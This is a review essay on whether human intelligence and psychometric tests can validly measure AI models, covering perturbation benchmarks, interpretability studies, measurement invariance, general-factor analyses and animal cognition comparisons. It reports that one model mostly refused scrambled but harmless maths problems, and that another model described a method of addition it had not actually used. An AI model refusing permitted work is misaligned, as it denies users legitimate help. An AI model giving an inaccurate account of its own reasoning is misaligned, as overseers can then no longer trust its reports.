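Vafa and colleagues also ran a small version of the experiment on three language models: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions of a planet and 10 values of the force, without being told that the values were forces, and had to fill in the other 440. Most of the results were poor, although the models' training data must include plenty of text about Newton's law. The test covered only five solar systems.

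In a follow-up, *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the orbit model's failure to how its input positions were encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own label instead of using ordinary numbers, so at the start of training two neighbouring bins were as unrelated as two random words. The model never learned an accurate map of space from these labels, so it couldn't work out distances or a force that depends on them.

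Liu and colleagues trained new models on plain coordinates, adding random noise to stop small errors from building up. When a model was given the last 100 positions, the researchers could read the dimensions of the ellipse from its internal activity almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998). When it was given only the last two, they could read the force instead (R² of about 0.999). Two positions are enough for Newton's method because they give the planet's location and velocity, but they are too few to determine the ellipse.

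So the original model failed because of how it received its data, and transformers in general can learn something like Newton's law. But the models that tracked Kepler's ellipses made more accurate predictions than the ones that tracked Newton's forces, so anyone choosing between them by score would have picked the ones that tracked ellipses.

### Changing familiar problems

A third kind of experiment alters problems that models can already solve. In *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), researchers at Apple took 100 problems from a popular benchmark of primary-school arithmetic and made 50 versions of each by changing the names and numbers. Of the 25 models tested, 21 scored unusually high on the original problems compared with the new versions, perhaps because the originals had leaked into the training data. The difference was negligible for some models, including GPT-4o.

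The models did much worse when Mirzadeh and colleagues added an irrelevant remark to a problem. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Remarks like this cut the accuracy of the worst-affected model by more than 65%. The researchers suspected that the models were copying patterns of reasoning from their training data.

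People make similar mistakes. Around 1980, researchers in Grenoble told primary-school children that there were 26 sheep and 10 goats on a ship and asked how old the captain was. Most of the children combined the numbers and gave an age. Every number in a school problem usually matters, so children and models may use them all because examiners usually expect it. But this doesn't fully explain the models' mistakes, since two of them did no better after seeing eight worked examples that reached the right answer without using an irrelevant remark.

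Newer models seem largely free of this weakness. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) reused the same 100 problems and found that distracting material made performance collapse only in GPT-4o-mini, not in the more recent o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) tested a later model, Claude Haiku 4.5, on the versions with changed names and numbers, but not on the ones with irrelevant remarks. Those versions had been public for months before that model's training data ended, so the data may have included them.

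Harder alterations reduce the accuracy of 2026 models by very different amounts. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) scrambled problems from a demanding American school mathematics competition in 13 ways, for example by reversing every word or writing the problem in a zigzag across a grid. In nearly every case they told the model how to unscramble the text. GPT-5.4 lost 3% of its accuracy on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%, while two smaller models that anyone can download lost about half. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, mostly because it refused to answer. Its safety filters may have mistaken the scrambled text for an attack.

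Even the good results varied with the layout of the text. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99% when the text ran back and forth along the rows of a grid and 65% when it ran up and down the columns, a change that would make little difference to a person working on paper. The competition problems date from 2024 and 2025, so a model might have recognised some of them once it had unscrambled the text.

Other tests have found weaknesses in the same generation of models:

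- *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) added simulated typing errors to questions. GPT-5.4 lost about 15 percentage points with its reasoning mode on, more than with it off. Random typing errors can destroy information, unlike scrambling, so some of these questions may have become impossible to answer.
- *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) asked models to predict what short computer programs would do. GPT-5.2 was right 99% of the time but dropped by almost 20 on the paper's measure of robustness when the researchers altered the tests. Gemini 3 Pro held steady, yet when a program was going to crash, it predicted a crash only 51% of the time.
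- *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) reports a competition problem that GPT-5.2 always solved in its original wording and solved only 60% of the time after a rephrasing. The organisers picked out this problem as an example, so it doesn't show how often such drops happen.

The largest drops come from altering the content of a task. *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (2026) gave eight models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, scientific tasks with many steps and tampered with the data or statistical evidence. The models' accuracy fell by 34% to 53%, but their progress through the steps fell by less than 4%. Human scientists sometimes miss bad data too, so a comparison with people would be especially useful here.

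A wrong answer to an altered problem may also have a narrower cause than a general lack of understanding. Keller and Eisenmann describe a test of whether someone can track another person's beliefs, in which a character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and should expect it to contain chocolate. In 2023 the psychologist Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, and GPT-3.5, which had passed the original test, often still answered that the character believed it held chocolate. Other researchers later found that many such errors disappeared when the story spelled out what follows from the bag being transparent. Those errors came from a gap in the models' knowledge of transparent things rather than a failure to represent beliefs.

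### What researchers have found inside models

Some researchers look for understanding in a model's internal activity rather than inferring it from the model's answers. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it a board. They could read the position of the pieces from the model's activity. When they changed that activity as if one piece had flipped colour, the model predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. It had learned a representation of the board from the move lists alone and was using it to predict moves.

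Vafa and colleagues got a less favorable result for Othello. Their models almost always predicted legal moves, but when they had to reconstruct the whole board, they often made mistakes that didn't affect which moves were legal. The models seemed to have kept only as much of the board as their original task required. What they kept was still useful for other tasks. After some training to tell which player had more pieces, a transformer that had already learned from Othello games was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for one that hadn't.

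The two findings are compatible because Li's experiment shows that a model can use a representation for the task it was trained on, while Vafa and colleagues tested whether a model relies on such a representation when it learns something new. Liu and colleagues showed that they could read the force from the model's activity, but that doesn't prove the model uses it. They also knew in advance what to look for.

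Researchers have also found general procedures inside models. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer to add numbers on an imaginary clock with 113 hours, using only 30% of the possible sums. At first it memorised those sums and got the rest wrong, but after much more training it got almost all of the rest right. By examining its internal activity, the researchers found that it was turning each number into an angle and combining the angles, a method that works for any sum.

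Full-scale language models are harder to study. In 2025 Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku named the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The model first activated a representation of Texas and then reached Austin. When the researchers replaced that representation with one of California, it answered Sacramento. They also found that it added 36 and 59 by two parallel routes, one for the rough size of the answer and one for the last digit. When they asked how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, which is a valid method but not the one it had used. A model's correct explanation is therefore poor evidence of how it does the task. Mancoridis and colleagues found much the same problem with definitions.

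Keller and Eisenmann argue, contrary to critics, that training a language model only to predict the next word doesn't limit it to memorising, because a general procedure is often the best way to predict. But Vafa and colleagues point out that some researchers who looked inside models that play Othello or do arithmetic found a collection of rules of thumb rather than a single coherent method. Most of this work uses small or older models. The companies that make the strongest models of 2026 keep their internal workings private, so outsiders can study these models only by asking them questions.

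### Breadth of use and breadth of subject

A machine can be broad in the subjects it covers or in what it can do within each subject. Human exams mostly vary the subject, because someone who can answer exam questions on a topic can usually do other things with it. These experiments show that we can't safely assume this of machines. A single new task exposed the problem with the orbit model's grasp of gravity. Testing the model on a million more solar systems would have raised everyone's confidence in it without revealing anything about that grasp.

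High marks in exams on 50 subjects wouldn't show that a machine far exceeds the best human minds in virtually all domains, since the machine might fail at other uses of the same knowledge. Showing that would require evidence from many kinds of task in each subject.

Philosophers who think understanding requires more than success at new tasks have little reason to change their minds. Block's imaginary lookup table would pass every test of this kind if its programmers made no mistakes, so failing one can't reveal what he thought the table lacked. Evidence about how models work internally is relevant to his argument, because a model that adds by combining angles isn't looking up stored answers. That evidence doesn't affect Searle's argument, which applies even to a computer that follows the right procedure.

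## Statistical studies of whether human tests transfer to machines

Psychologists had to compare unlike test-takers long before language models existed. An English vocabulary test gives a poor estimate of the intelligence of a child who arrived from Brazil last month, even if it works well for her classmates. Statistical methods can detect when a test works differently in two groups, and researchers have begun to apply them to people and machines.

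### When equal scores mean equal abilities

A simple model of a test treats the score as a straight-line function of ability:

score = intercept + loading × ability

The intercept is what a test-taker with an ability of zero would score. The loading is the number of points that each extra unit of ability adds. (Real models also include random error.)

Suppose the intercept for people is 10 and the loading is 2. A person with an ability of 15 scores 10 + 2 × 15 = 40. A machine might have an intercept of 30, because it memorised many of the answers in training, and a loading of only 0.5, because its success on the other questions depends mostly on something other than the ability. A machine with an ability of 20 would then also score 30 + 0.5 × 20 = 40, even though it is more able than the person.

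Comparisons over time are also misleading. If both abilities improve by 10 units, the person's score rises to 60 and the machine's to only 45. Someone who applied the human equation to the machine would conclude that it had improved by only 2.5 units. The person would also seem far ahead, although the machine's ability is now 30 and the person's is 25.

A test has measurement invariance if belonging to one group or the other makes no such difference. The formal definition, which William Meredith gave in 1993, is

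F(X | ability, group) = F(X | ability)

where X is the score and F is its distribution. In words, test-takers with the same ability have the same chance of getting each score, whichever group they belong to. A weaker version requires only equal loadings. With equal loadings, researchers can compare how much two groups have improved, but they can't tell which is ahead.

Researchers can't observe ability directly, so they give a test with many questions to a sample from each group and use the correlations among the answers to estimate an intercept and a loading for every question. If these estimates differ between the groups, either the test is faulty for one group or the ability takes a different form there.

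Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, argue that a machine's score on a human test means little until someone has made this check. They compare such testing to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but the robot has no pulse, so a reading of zero wouldn't mean it had died.

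The comparison is a good warning, but it depends on intelligence being like a pulse, which a robot doesn't have. Intelligence might be more like temperature, which both a robot arm and a human arm have. Checking for invariance provides evidence about which of the two intelligence more closely resembles.

### Personality and attitude tests

Most of the research so far concerns personality. Sühr and colleagues give an example from a questionnaire based on the Big Five, the standard model of personality. People rate how well statements describe them, and the statement "is inventive, finds clever ways to do things" is supposed to measure open-mindedness. Among 470 people, its loading on that trait was 0.60, so open-mindedness accounted for 36% (0.60²) of the variation in their answers. When GPT-4 filled in the questionnaire 100 times, the loading was 0.25, which accounts for only about 6%.

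This result is weaker than it looks, because the human figure comes from 470 people and the other from one model answering repeatedly. If one person filled in a questionnaire 100 times, the answers would vary with mood and carelessness, and they might not show the Big Five either. Sühr and colleagues accept that treating a single model as a population is disputable, but they add that invariance also failed in earlier experiments where researchers had a model answer as many different characters.

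An average score that looks human is not good evidence of a human-like personality. On a scale from 1 to 5, people's average scores for the Big Five personality traits fall between about 2.9 and 3.7. Questionnaires usually word about half the statements so that agreeing with them lowers the score. A program that answered 5 to every statement would therefore average about (5 + 1) / 2 = 3, which is within the human range.

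*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) examines whether test scores predict what models do. The researchers gave 17 models standard questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality, then set them related practical tasks. For sexism, the models wrote reference letters for men and women, and the researchers counted words that reflect gender stereotypes. For racism, the models recommended neighbourhoods to otherwise identical white and Black users who were moving house.

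The models with the most sexist or racist scores on the questionnaires tended to show less of the same bias in the tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored low for sexism but filled its letters for women with praise for their warmth. Jung and colleagues suggest that blunt statements about women or Black people may trigger safety training that a request for a letter doesn't. Many models also changed their answers when the researchers reversed the order of the options. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, kept only 19% of its answers on the sexism questionnaire.

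Sühr and colleagues recommend building new tests for AI, but a new test can have the same problem. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) describes a new test of 300 questions about language models' habits, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers. Twenty-five models answered each question 30 times. Their answers fell into five consistent traits, but the scores correlated only 0.09 on average with people's ratings of the models' writing. The highest correlation was 0.40, for long-windedness, and with only 25 models even that could have been chance.

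All of these studies concern traits and attitudes, so they are only weak evidence about whether intelligence tests transfer to machines. A personality questionnaire records how a model describes itself, and a model that acts recklessly can still describe itself as cautious. An ability test, such as a set of matrix puzzles, instead scores the model on the problems it solves.

In the study by Jung and colleagues, models that scored higher for sexism also tended to score higher for racism, with a correlation of 0.47, much as theory and research on people would predict. Yet neither score was a good guide to the models' behaviour. This matters for ability tests because it means that the expected pattern of correlations between tests is not enough to show that they measure in machines what they measure in people.

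### Ability tests

Nobody seems to have published a full invariance study of an intelligence test, with separate estimates for people and for a varied set of AI models. The closest research is on using language models to find out how hard new exam questions are, which would be cheaper for publishers than trying the questions out on people, as they do now.

Models can stand in for human test-takers only if both find the same questions hard. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) compared 18 models with human test-takers in three subjects and found none reliable enough to replace them. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) reviews later work in which models often ranked questions by difficulty much as people did, though how closely varied widely between tests. Ten models systematically underestimated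 the difficulty of 1,031 questions from a national exam in Brazil.

In the equation for a test score, an easy question has a high intercept. If a question is easy for people and hard for models, its intercept probably differs between the two groups, which is one way invariance fails. However, these studies didn't estimate how strongly each question depends on ability in each group, so they don't conclusively show whether invariance holds.

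High scores are a further obstacle, because if every machine gets nearly every question right, their scores vary too little for researchers to estimate a loading. On the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a set of American school tests, strong general-purpose models reach the 95th to 99th percentile of students in mathematics and reading. In another study, OpenAI's o1 model got 99% right even when told to answer as different kinds of people.

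Harder questions would help only up to a point. Checking for invariance means comparing machines with people, so the questions also have to separate more able people from less able ones. A superintelligence would by definition far outperform the best people at almost everything, so a question hard enough to test it would be too hard for any person. Researchers could therefore check for invariance only in weaker machines and then assume that the result held for much stronger ones.

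The same test score can also predict different behavior in a machine than in a person. Bar examiners don't need to test whether candidates invent court cases, because people who know enough law to pass hardly ever do. GPT-4 passed the American bar exam, and Sühr and colleagues contrast such results with a case in Wyoming, where a federal judge sanctioned three lawyers for citing cases that an AI system had made up. The exam may measure a machine's legal knowledge well, but a pass doesn't give the same assurance that the machine won't invent cases as it does for a person.

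### A general factor in AI scores

Other researchers have looked for a general factor among AI models. Spearman's method for finding g needs only a table of test-takers and their scores, so it works just as well on models and benchmarks.

In 2024 David Ilić and Gilles Gignac analysed the scores of 591 language models on 12 benchmarks. Krakauer reports that a single factor accounted for about 66% of the variation, compared with 40% to 60% in people. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found a factor that accounted for 75% of the variation across 156 models and ten benchmarks. Krakauer's own figure is 90%, for 19 models and five benchmarks covering general knowledge, primary-school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science.

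Like g, the factor describes only how test-takers differ, so these percentages don't mean that AI models have more general intelligence than people. If every model had scored 20 points lower on every benchmark, the percentages would be the same.

The percentages also depend heavily on which test-takers the researchers include. If a psychologist tested six-year-olds and sixteen-year-olds together, the older children would do better on every test, and a very strong general factor would appear. Psychologists avoid this by comparing children of the same age. But a sample of AI models usually mixes small models with models hundreds of times larger, and old models with new ones.

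Kearns (2026), in the Oxford master's thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, examined the effect of a language model's size, meaning its number of adjustable values. Larger models do better on most benchmarks, so the standard method tends to extract a factor that largely reflects size. When Kearns included size in the statistical model, the dominant factor disappeared, several narrower abilities remained, and the fit to the data improved.

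Kearns treats this as a flaw in the earlier studies, because they were meant to find an ability and found a design choice instead. A defender of general intelligence could reply that the design choice is a common cause. If neuroscientists discovered that people with high g had more connections in some part of the brain, psychologists would say the discovery explained g, and few would conclude that g didn't exist.

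The reply is a fair defence of a general factor in machines, but it doesn't show that this factor is the same as g in people. Machines differ in their general factor partly because companies spend more on some than on others, which is not why people differ in g. The two factors may have the same statistical form but quite different causes. If so, a machine that was far ahead on one would not necessarily be far ahead on the other.

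Later models tend to be better at everything. In Krakauer's data, release date accounts for between 47% and 72% of the variation in scores, depending on the benchmark. When he subtracted a straight-line trend over time, the general factor fell from 90% to 77%, so the trend explains only part of it. The correction doesn't remove differences in size between models released at the same time, such as a company's best model and its cheaper one.

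**Shared training data.** Most models learn from overlapping collections of internet text. A developer who collects more text or cleans it better will improve a model's performance in law, chemistry and programming together, even if the model uses separate skills for each. Many models are also adapted copies of others. Sühr and colleagues point out that one public leaderboard lists about 4,500 models built from very few originals, so a sample of several hundred models may contain far fewer independent cases.

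Developers know which benchmarks their customers look at, and those who work hardest to raise one score probably work to raise the others, which can make the scores correlate. People who take an IQ test seldom have a company working to raise their scores. Designers of new benchmarks can strengthen the correlation if they judge a benchmark by whether the models that did well on the old ones also do well on it. If the old benchmarks mainly measured model size, the new one will too.

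These explanations can all be partly true. To separate them, researchers could train many models of the same size, some on the same data and some on different data, and see which correlations remained, a kind of experiment that psychologists can't run on children.

### Whether the general factor is weakening

Krakauer also argues that the general factor has risen and fallen. On four benchmarks, it accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024. That share fell to 80% among seven models from the next six months, and to 64% among four models released later. He attributes the fall to specialisation. In the first period, every company was mostly building larger versions of the same kind of model, but some later turned to models that reason at length or use tools.

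The last figure rests on too few models to mean much, as Krakauer acknowledges. To see what chance alone would produce, he shuffled the scores to remove any real connection between benchmarks. With seven models and four benchmarks, the leading factor in the shuffled data still reached 64% about one time in 20. With four models, chance would produce a figure that high more often. He also found a fall from 92% to 77% on five benchmarks, with seven models in each period, which is better evidence but still weak.

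He also sees evidence of specialisation in the correlations between benchmarks after he subtracts the general factor. Seven of the ten are negative, with an average of −0.24, and he concludes that models gain some abilities at the expense of others. But the subtraction alone would produce nearly the same result.

The five benchmarks depend almost equally on the general factor, so removing it is much like subtracting each model's average score. Each model's remainders then add up to roughly zero, so a model that is above its average on one benchmark must be below it on another. If the remainders vary equally across the five benchmarks, the correlations between them must average about −0.25, whether or not there are any trade-offs.

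The correlations that remained positive are more informative. Competition mathematics correlated with graduate-level science, and primary-school arithmetic with programming, whereas classifications of human abilities put both kinds of mathematics in the same group. The sample was only 19 models, but the result suggests that machine abilities may be grouped differently from human ones.

Ilić and Gignac found little evidence of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, and thought the scores mostly reflected acquired knowledge. They therefore proposed calling the general factor they found artificial general achievement. Newer models have since done very well on tests of unfamiliar problems, such as ARC-AGI-2. But the distinction still matters, because a general factor in scores on knowledge tests would look much the same whether models reasoned well or had acquired a lot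 of knowledge in training.

An intelligence realist can take some encouragement from these studies, because a single ranking describes the differences between AI models fairly well, at least on the benchmarks people have chosen. To put humans on the same ranking, researchers would still need to show that the tests measure the same thing in humans as in AI models.

### A definition of AGI built from human tests

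Hendrycks and colleagues measure a machine against the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, rather than against other models. They score it on the ten broad abilities they took from CHC theory, each worth up to 10 points out of 100.

The tasks resemble those in tests for people. For general knowledge, a system might have to say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete. For long-term memory storage, it might have to name someone it met yesterday. Retrieval includes 4 points for not making things up. An examiner could test this by asking about Napoleon's campaign in South Africa, where he never fought. The authors describe the abilities and give examples but don't set fixed questions, and anyone can grade a system with the best tests available.

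They published scores for two models:

| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
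| Total | 27 | 57 |

The project's website still listed only these two models in August 2026, so there are no official scores for later generations. Models have improved a lot since GPT-5, so 57% is probably a poor estimate for the best current systems.

GPT-5 gets full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories. Researchers call this a jagged profile, meaning that a system is far above the human level in some abilities and below it in others. The table shows only the weaknesses clearly. A system gets the full 10 points for mathematics if it can do the arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus that a highly proficient adult can do, and it would get no more for also proving theorems that no mathematician had been able to prove.

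The score therefore has a ceiling, as IQ scores do, and does not extend to superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues define superintelligence separately, using Bostrom's words.

They didn't test for measurement invariance, and their framework depends on the human domains being a sensible way to divide up a machine's abilities. This is most doubtful when a machine does a task in an unusual way. In people, repeating a list of digits tests how much they can hold in mind. A language model normally has the whole list in its input, so the same task may measure something much less interesting.

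Hendrycks and colleagues recognise a version of this problem, which they call "capability contortions". A model that can't form lasting memories can reread a very long record of earlier work whenever it needs to remember something, and a model with unreliable recall can search the internet. The researchers argue that such workarounds hide weaknesses. For example, rereading the whole record is slow, takes a lot of computing power, and eventually fails on jobs that build on weeks of experience.

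Krakauer takes nearly the opposite view of tools, arguing that testing a model without the tools it normally uses is like judging a literate person's intelligence while forbidding them to write. Most of what people achieve intellectually also depends on writing, libraries and calculators.

Whether it matters how a machine remembers depends on the purpose of the test. It should matter to someone who wants to know whether the machine has a human-like mind. But under most definitions of superintelligence, a machine that keeps excellent notes is as good as one with an excellent memory, unless its notes fail and it does the job worse.

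### Averaging a jagged profile

Any total score depends on how the test's designer weights the parts, and sometimes the weights are almost accidental. MMLU, a popular benchmark of general knowledge, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry, according to Sühr and colleagues. If the score is a simple average over all questions, a model that improves by 20 percentage points in law gains more than one that goes from zero to full marks in chemistry. By contrast, Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately gave each domain the same weight to reward breadth.

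Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to adding the domains up at all. With a simple average, a system that scores 100% in one domain and 0% in another gets the same total as a system that scores 50% in both. Fourati argues that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every domain, because a serious weakness in one can limit all the others. The proposed remedy is a family of averages,

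total = (average of sᵢᵖ)^(1/p)

where sᵢ is the score in each domain and p sets how severely the formula punishes weak spots. When p is 1, this is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together and takes a root, so that a single zero makes the total zero. Negative values of p are harsher still. Fourati's final score is the mean of the results for all values of p from −1 to 1.

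This method lowers GPT-5's score from 58% to 24% and GPT-4's from 27% to 7%. Fourati used slightly earlier figures, which gave GPT-5 one more point. Fourati adds that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, which were between 10% and 18%. This is weak support because percentages on two different tests aren't in the same unit and could agree by coincidence.

The new score also depends on an arbitrary choice. GPT-5's zero for memory storage would make its geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces the zero with one millionth of full marks, which gives a mean of 16%. Using one thousandth instead would nearly double the mean, to about 31%, even though a memory that scored one thousandth would be practically indistinguishable from no memory at all.

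The idea that every domain is essential is also doubtful. A deaf person might have full marks in nine domains and zero in auditory processing. Their overall score would be 90% using the ordinary average and 25% using the geometric mean, with the same millionth in place of zero. Few people would say that deafness removes three quarters of someone's intelligence, or even a tenth.

Hendrycks and colleagues had already warned that their total score could mislead. They note that a system could score 90% overall but zero on memory storage, which would leave it with a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile of scores. That seems right, because how much a weakness matters depends on the job. A machine that forgets everything overnight would be bad at running a company, but it might still be able to find a mathematical proof in an afternoon.

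A jagged profile is compatible with the finding that AI models have a strong general factor, because the general factor describes how models differ from one another, while the profile compares one model's abilities with a person's. If every model had excellent knowledge of facts and no lasting memory, they would all be jagged in the same way, but memory wouldn't affect the general factor because it wouldn't vary between them.

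A profile is also jagged only relative to some standard. Well-educated adults have an even profile on this scale because its designers chose the domains, and the level that earns full marks, to fit them. A scale designed around a computer could instead give full marks for multiplying 20-digit numbers in a millisecond, storing a million pages word for word and copying a file without an error. The computer would have an even profile, and people would score close to zero on all three tasks. If the scale also included recognising a friend's face, people would have a jagged profile.

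## What comparisons between species show about ranking unlike minds

Psychologists have tested animals for more than a century, so they have had much longer than AI researchers to learn how to compare minds that work differently from ours. They keep running into two problems. An animal may have an ability but fail the test for it, because the test relies on the wrong senses, the wrong body or a reward the animal doesn't want. An animal may also pass without the ability, by using a method the tester didn't think of.

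### Scores with the wrong cause

The Morris water maze is a standard test of spatial memory. On each trial, an experimenter puts a mouse into a different part of a pool that has a platform hidden just under the surface. A mouse that remembers where the platform is should swim almost straight to it, so researchers treat a short path as a sign of good memory.

*The causes of variation in learning and behavior* (Sauce and Matzel, 2013) describes an analysis of why some mice do better than others in a water maze. A tendency to swim along the wall accounted for 49% of the variation, floating and slow swimming for 19%, and memory for only 13%. Earlier researchers had tested mice with a disrupted gene and concluded that their spatial memory was normal. The later analysis separated memory from wall-hugging and floating, and showed that these mice did have impaired memory.

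The opposite mistake is to read too much into a high score. In one experiment, ten rats had to tell a new smell from one they had already met, with up to 72 smells to remember. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, found that most of the rats did about as well with many smells as with few. If each smell had taken up room in a limited working memory, they should have got worse as the number grew. The rats may have recognised smells as familiar, much as people recognise a face without keeping every known face in mind, so their high scores may not reflect an exceptional working memory.

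### Ayumu and the numerals

The best-known animal to outscore people on a mental test is Ayumu, a chimpanzee at Kyoto University. In 2004, when he was four, researchers began teaching him and other chimpanzees to touch the numerals 1 to 9 on a screen in ascending order. About a year later, they turned the task into a memory test by covering the remaining numerals with white squares as soon as the chimpanzee touched the first.

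Inoue and Matsuzawa (2007), in *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees*, report a harder version. Five numerals, such as 2, 3, 5, 8 and 9, appeared in random places for 650, 430 or 210 milliseconds before white squares replaced them. The player then had to touch the squares in ascending order, which a guesser would do correctly once in 120 attempts. At 210 milliseconds there is no time to look around the screen, yet Ayumu still got about 79% right, hardly worse than at 650 milliseconds. Nine university students took the same test, and all scored well below him at 210 milliseconds. Inoue and Matsuzawa concluded that young chimpanzees have a better working memory for numerals than human adults.

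The comparison favored Ayumu. He was the best of the three young chimpanzees, had practiced similar tasks for a long time, and did ten sessions of 50 trials, while each student did one. In *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans*, Silberberg and Kearns (2009) tested two people, whose accuracy rose to match Ayumu's with practice.

Roberts and Quillinan, in *The Chimp Challenge*, put a version of the task online as a game, and about 170 people played it. With five numerals, 66 of them came within 5% of Ayumu's score at 210 milliseconds or less. This result is less impressive because the game always used the numerals 1 to 5, whereas the sequences Ayumu saw had gaps. Half the players also did 24 trials or fewer, so some of the high scores were probably luck.

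People did far worse with nine numerals, succeeding in 3% of 2,347 attempts at the fastest speed. The best player managed 18%. Roberts and Quillinan cite reports of chimpanzees getting eight numerals right 80% of the time, and they conclude that chimpanzees are still ahead. Practice might explain part of this gap too, since they collected their data over a single month and Ayumu had trained for years. In their data, each extra thousand trials was associated with about 11 percentage points more numerals correct, although people who played more may have been better to begin with.

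A later study, *Sequence Order in the Range 1 to 19 by Chimpanzees*, again found Ayumu quicker than untrained people, this time at touching four numerals in order. He took about 0.7 seconds to respond, and they took between 1 and 1.5 seconds.

It is also unclear what ability the original task measures. *On the working memory of humans and great apes* (Read, Manrique and Walker, 2021) reviewed a wide range of experiments and put chimpanzees' working memory at about two items, roughly the level of a child of four or five, compared with about seven for human adults. *Chimpanzees' working memory similar to ours*, from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology, describes another experiment that found the two species similar. So researchers have found chimpanzees' working memory to be better than ours, similar or much worse, depending on the test.

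If Read and colleagues are right, Ayumu must have relied mainly on something else. Inoue and Matsuzawa compared his performance to eidetic imagery, the ability of some children to keep a detailed image of a scene after it has gone. Ayumu can reasonably be called excellent at this task, but the claim that he has a better memory than a student requires an argument about which task best represents memory.

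### General factors in mice and other animals

If many tests of animals reflected one general ability, a researcher's choice of test would matter less. There is some evidence of such an ability within species. Sauce and Matzel report an experiment in which 56 mice took five learning tests that made very different demands, such as telling smells apart and remembering what to fear. Mice that did well on one test tended to do well on the others, and a single factor accounted for 38% of the variation in their scores. The figure is similar in studies of people.

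The factor seems to extend beyond learning. In another test, mice learned that seeing a particular toy animal meant food was under its partner. The experimenters then showed them a new toy and let them search among several familiar toys and another new one. The familiar toys all had partners already, so a mouse that could reason by elimination would look under the new one. Success correlated 0.44 with the mice's general learning scores.

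According to *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)*, most of the bird species tested so far show a similar factor. Song sparrows are an exception, since it took two factors to explain their scores. Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2016), in *The evolution of general intelligence*, judge that the studies of rodents and primates are consistent with general intelligence, but they want more proof that the factor is general intelligence. *General cognitive performance declines with female age* raises the concern that all the tests in a battery might depend on the same simple kind of learning by association, which would produce a factor without any broader ability behind it.

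Even if every species had a real general factor, that wouldn't put them all on one scale. *A Dopaminergic Gene Cluster in the Prefrontal Cortex Predicts Performance* likens a mouse's factor score to an IQ because it gives the animal's place among the mice in the study. The average mouse scores zero, and so does the average person in a study of people. If we converted the scores to IQs, a bright mouse might score 115, but that wouldn't make it more intelligent than a person who scored 100. To compare them, we would have to give both species the same tests and show that the tests had measurement invariance.

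Sauce and Matzel's example of scurvy also illustrates a deeper reason. People get scurvy if they eat too little vitamin C. Most mammals don't, because they make their own, but all humans carry a broken version of one of the genes needed to make it. Diet therefore explains why one sailor gets scurvy and another doesn't, while the gene explains why the sailor gets it and the ship's dog, eating the same food, doesn't. Similarly, whatever makes one mouse cleverer than another may have little to do with what makes people cleverer than mice.

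Some researchers also look for a general factor between species, treating each species as a single test-taker. This can produce a ranking of species on a set of tasks. But a general factor within each species doesn't guarantee that one exists between them.

### Judging other minds by an ideal human

The philosopher Cameron Buckner uses the term "anthropofabulation" for a different mistake, which is to take human performance as the standard for intelligence and then exaggerate how good it is. For example, a researcher might deny that a crow understands a tool because it fumbled its way to the solution, even though most people work out an unfamiliar hotel shower in much the same way and nobody concludes that they lack understanding.

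Researchers can avoid this mistake by testing people under the same conditions as the animal, with the same practice and no extra hints, and comparing the animal with how people actually perform. Buckner has since applied the warning to research on neural networks. It also applies to the experiment in which language models defined concepts correctly but often failed to apply them, because the researchers didn't check how often people fail in the same way.

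The warning applies when we ask whether another mind matches ours, but it applies less when we ask whether a machine is good enough for a job. For example, an engineer who wants a program to check a bridge design may reasonably demand that it make fewer mistakes than any person does.

### What a test for any species or machine would need

Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2013) ask in *On the universality of cognitive tests* whether one test could suit people, animals, machines and even plants. They explain that IQ tests are unsuitable because in 2003 Dowe and a colleague wrote a very small program that scored relatively well on many of them, though nobody would call it intelligent.

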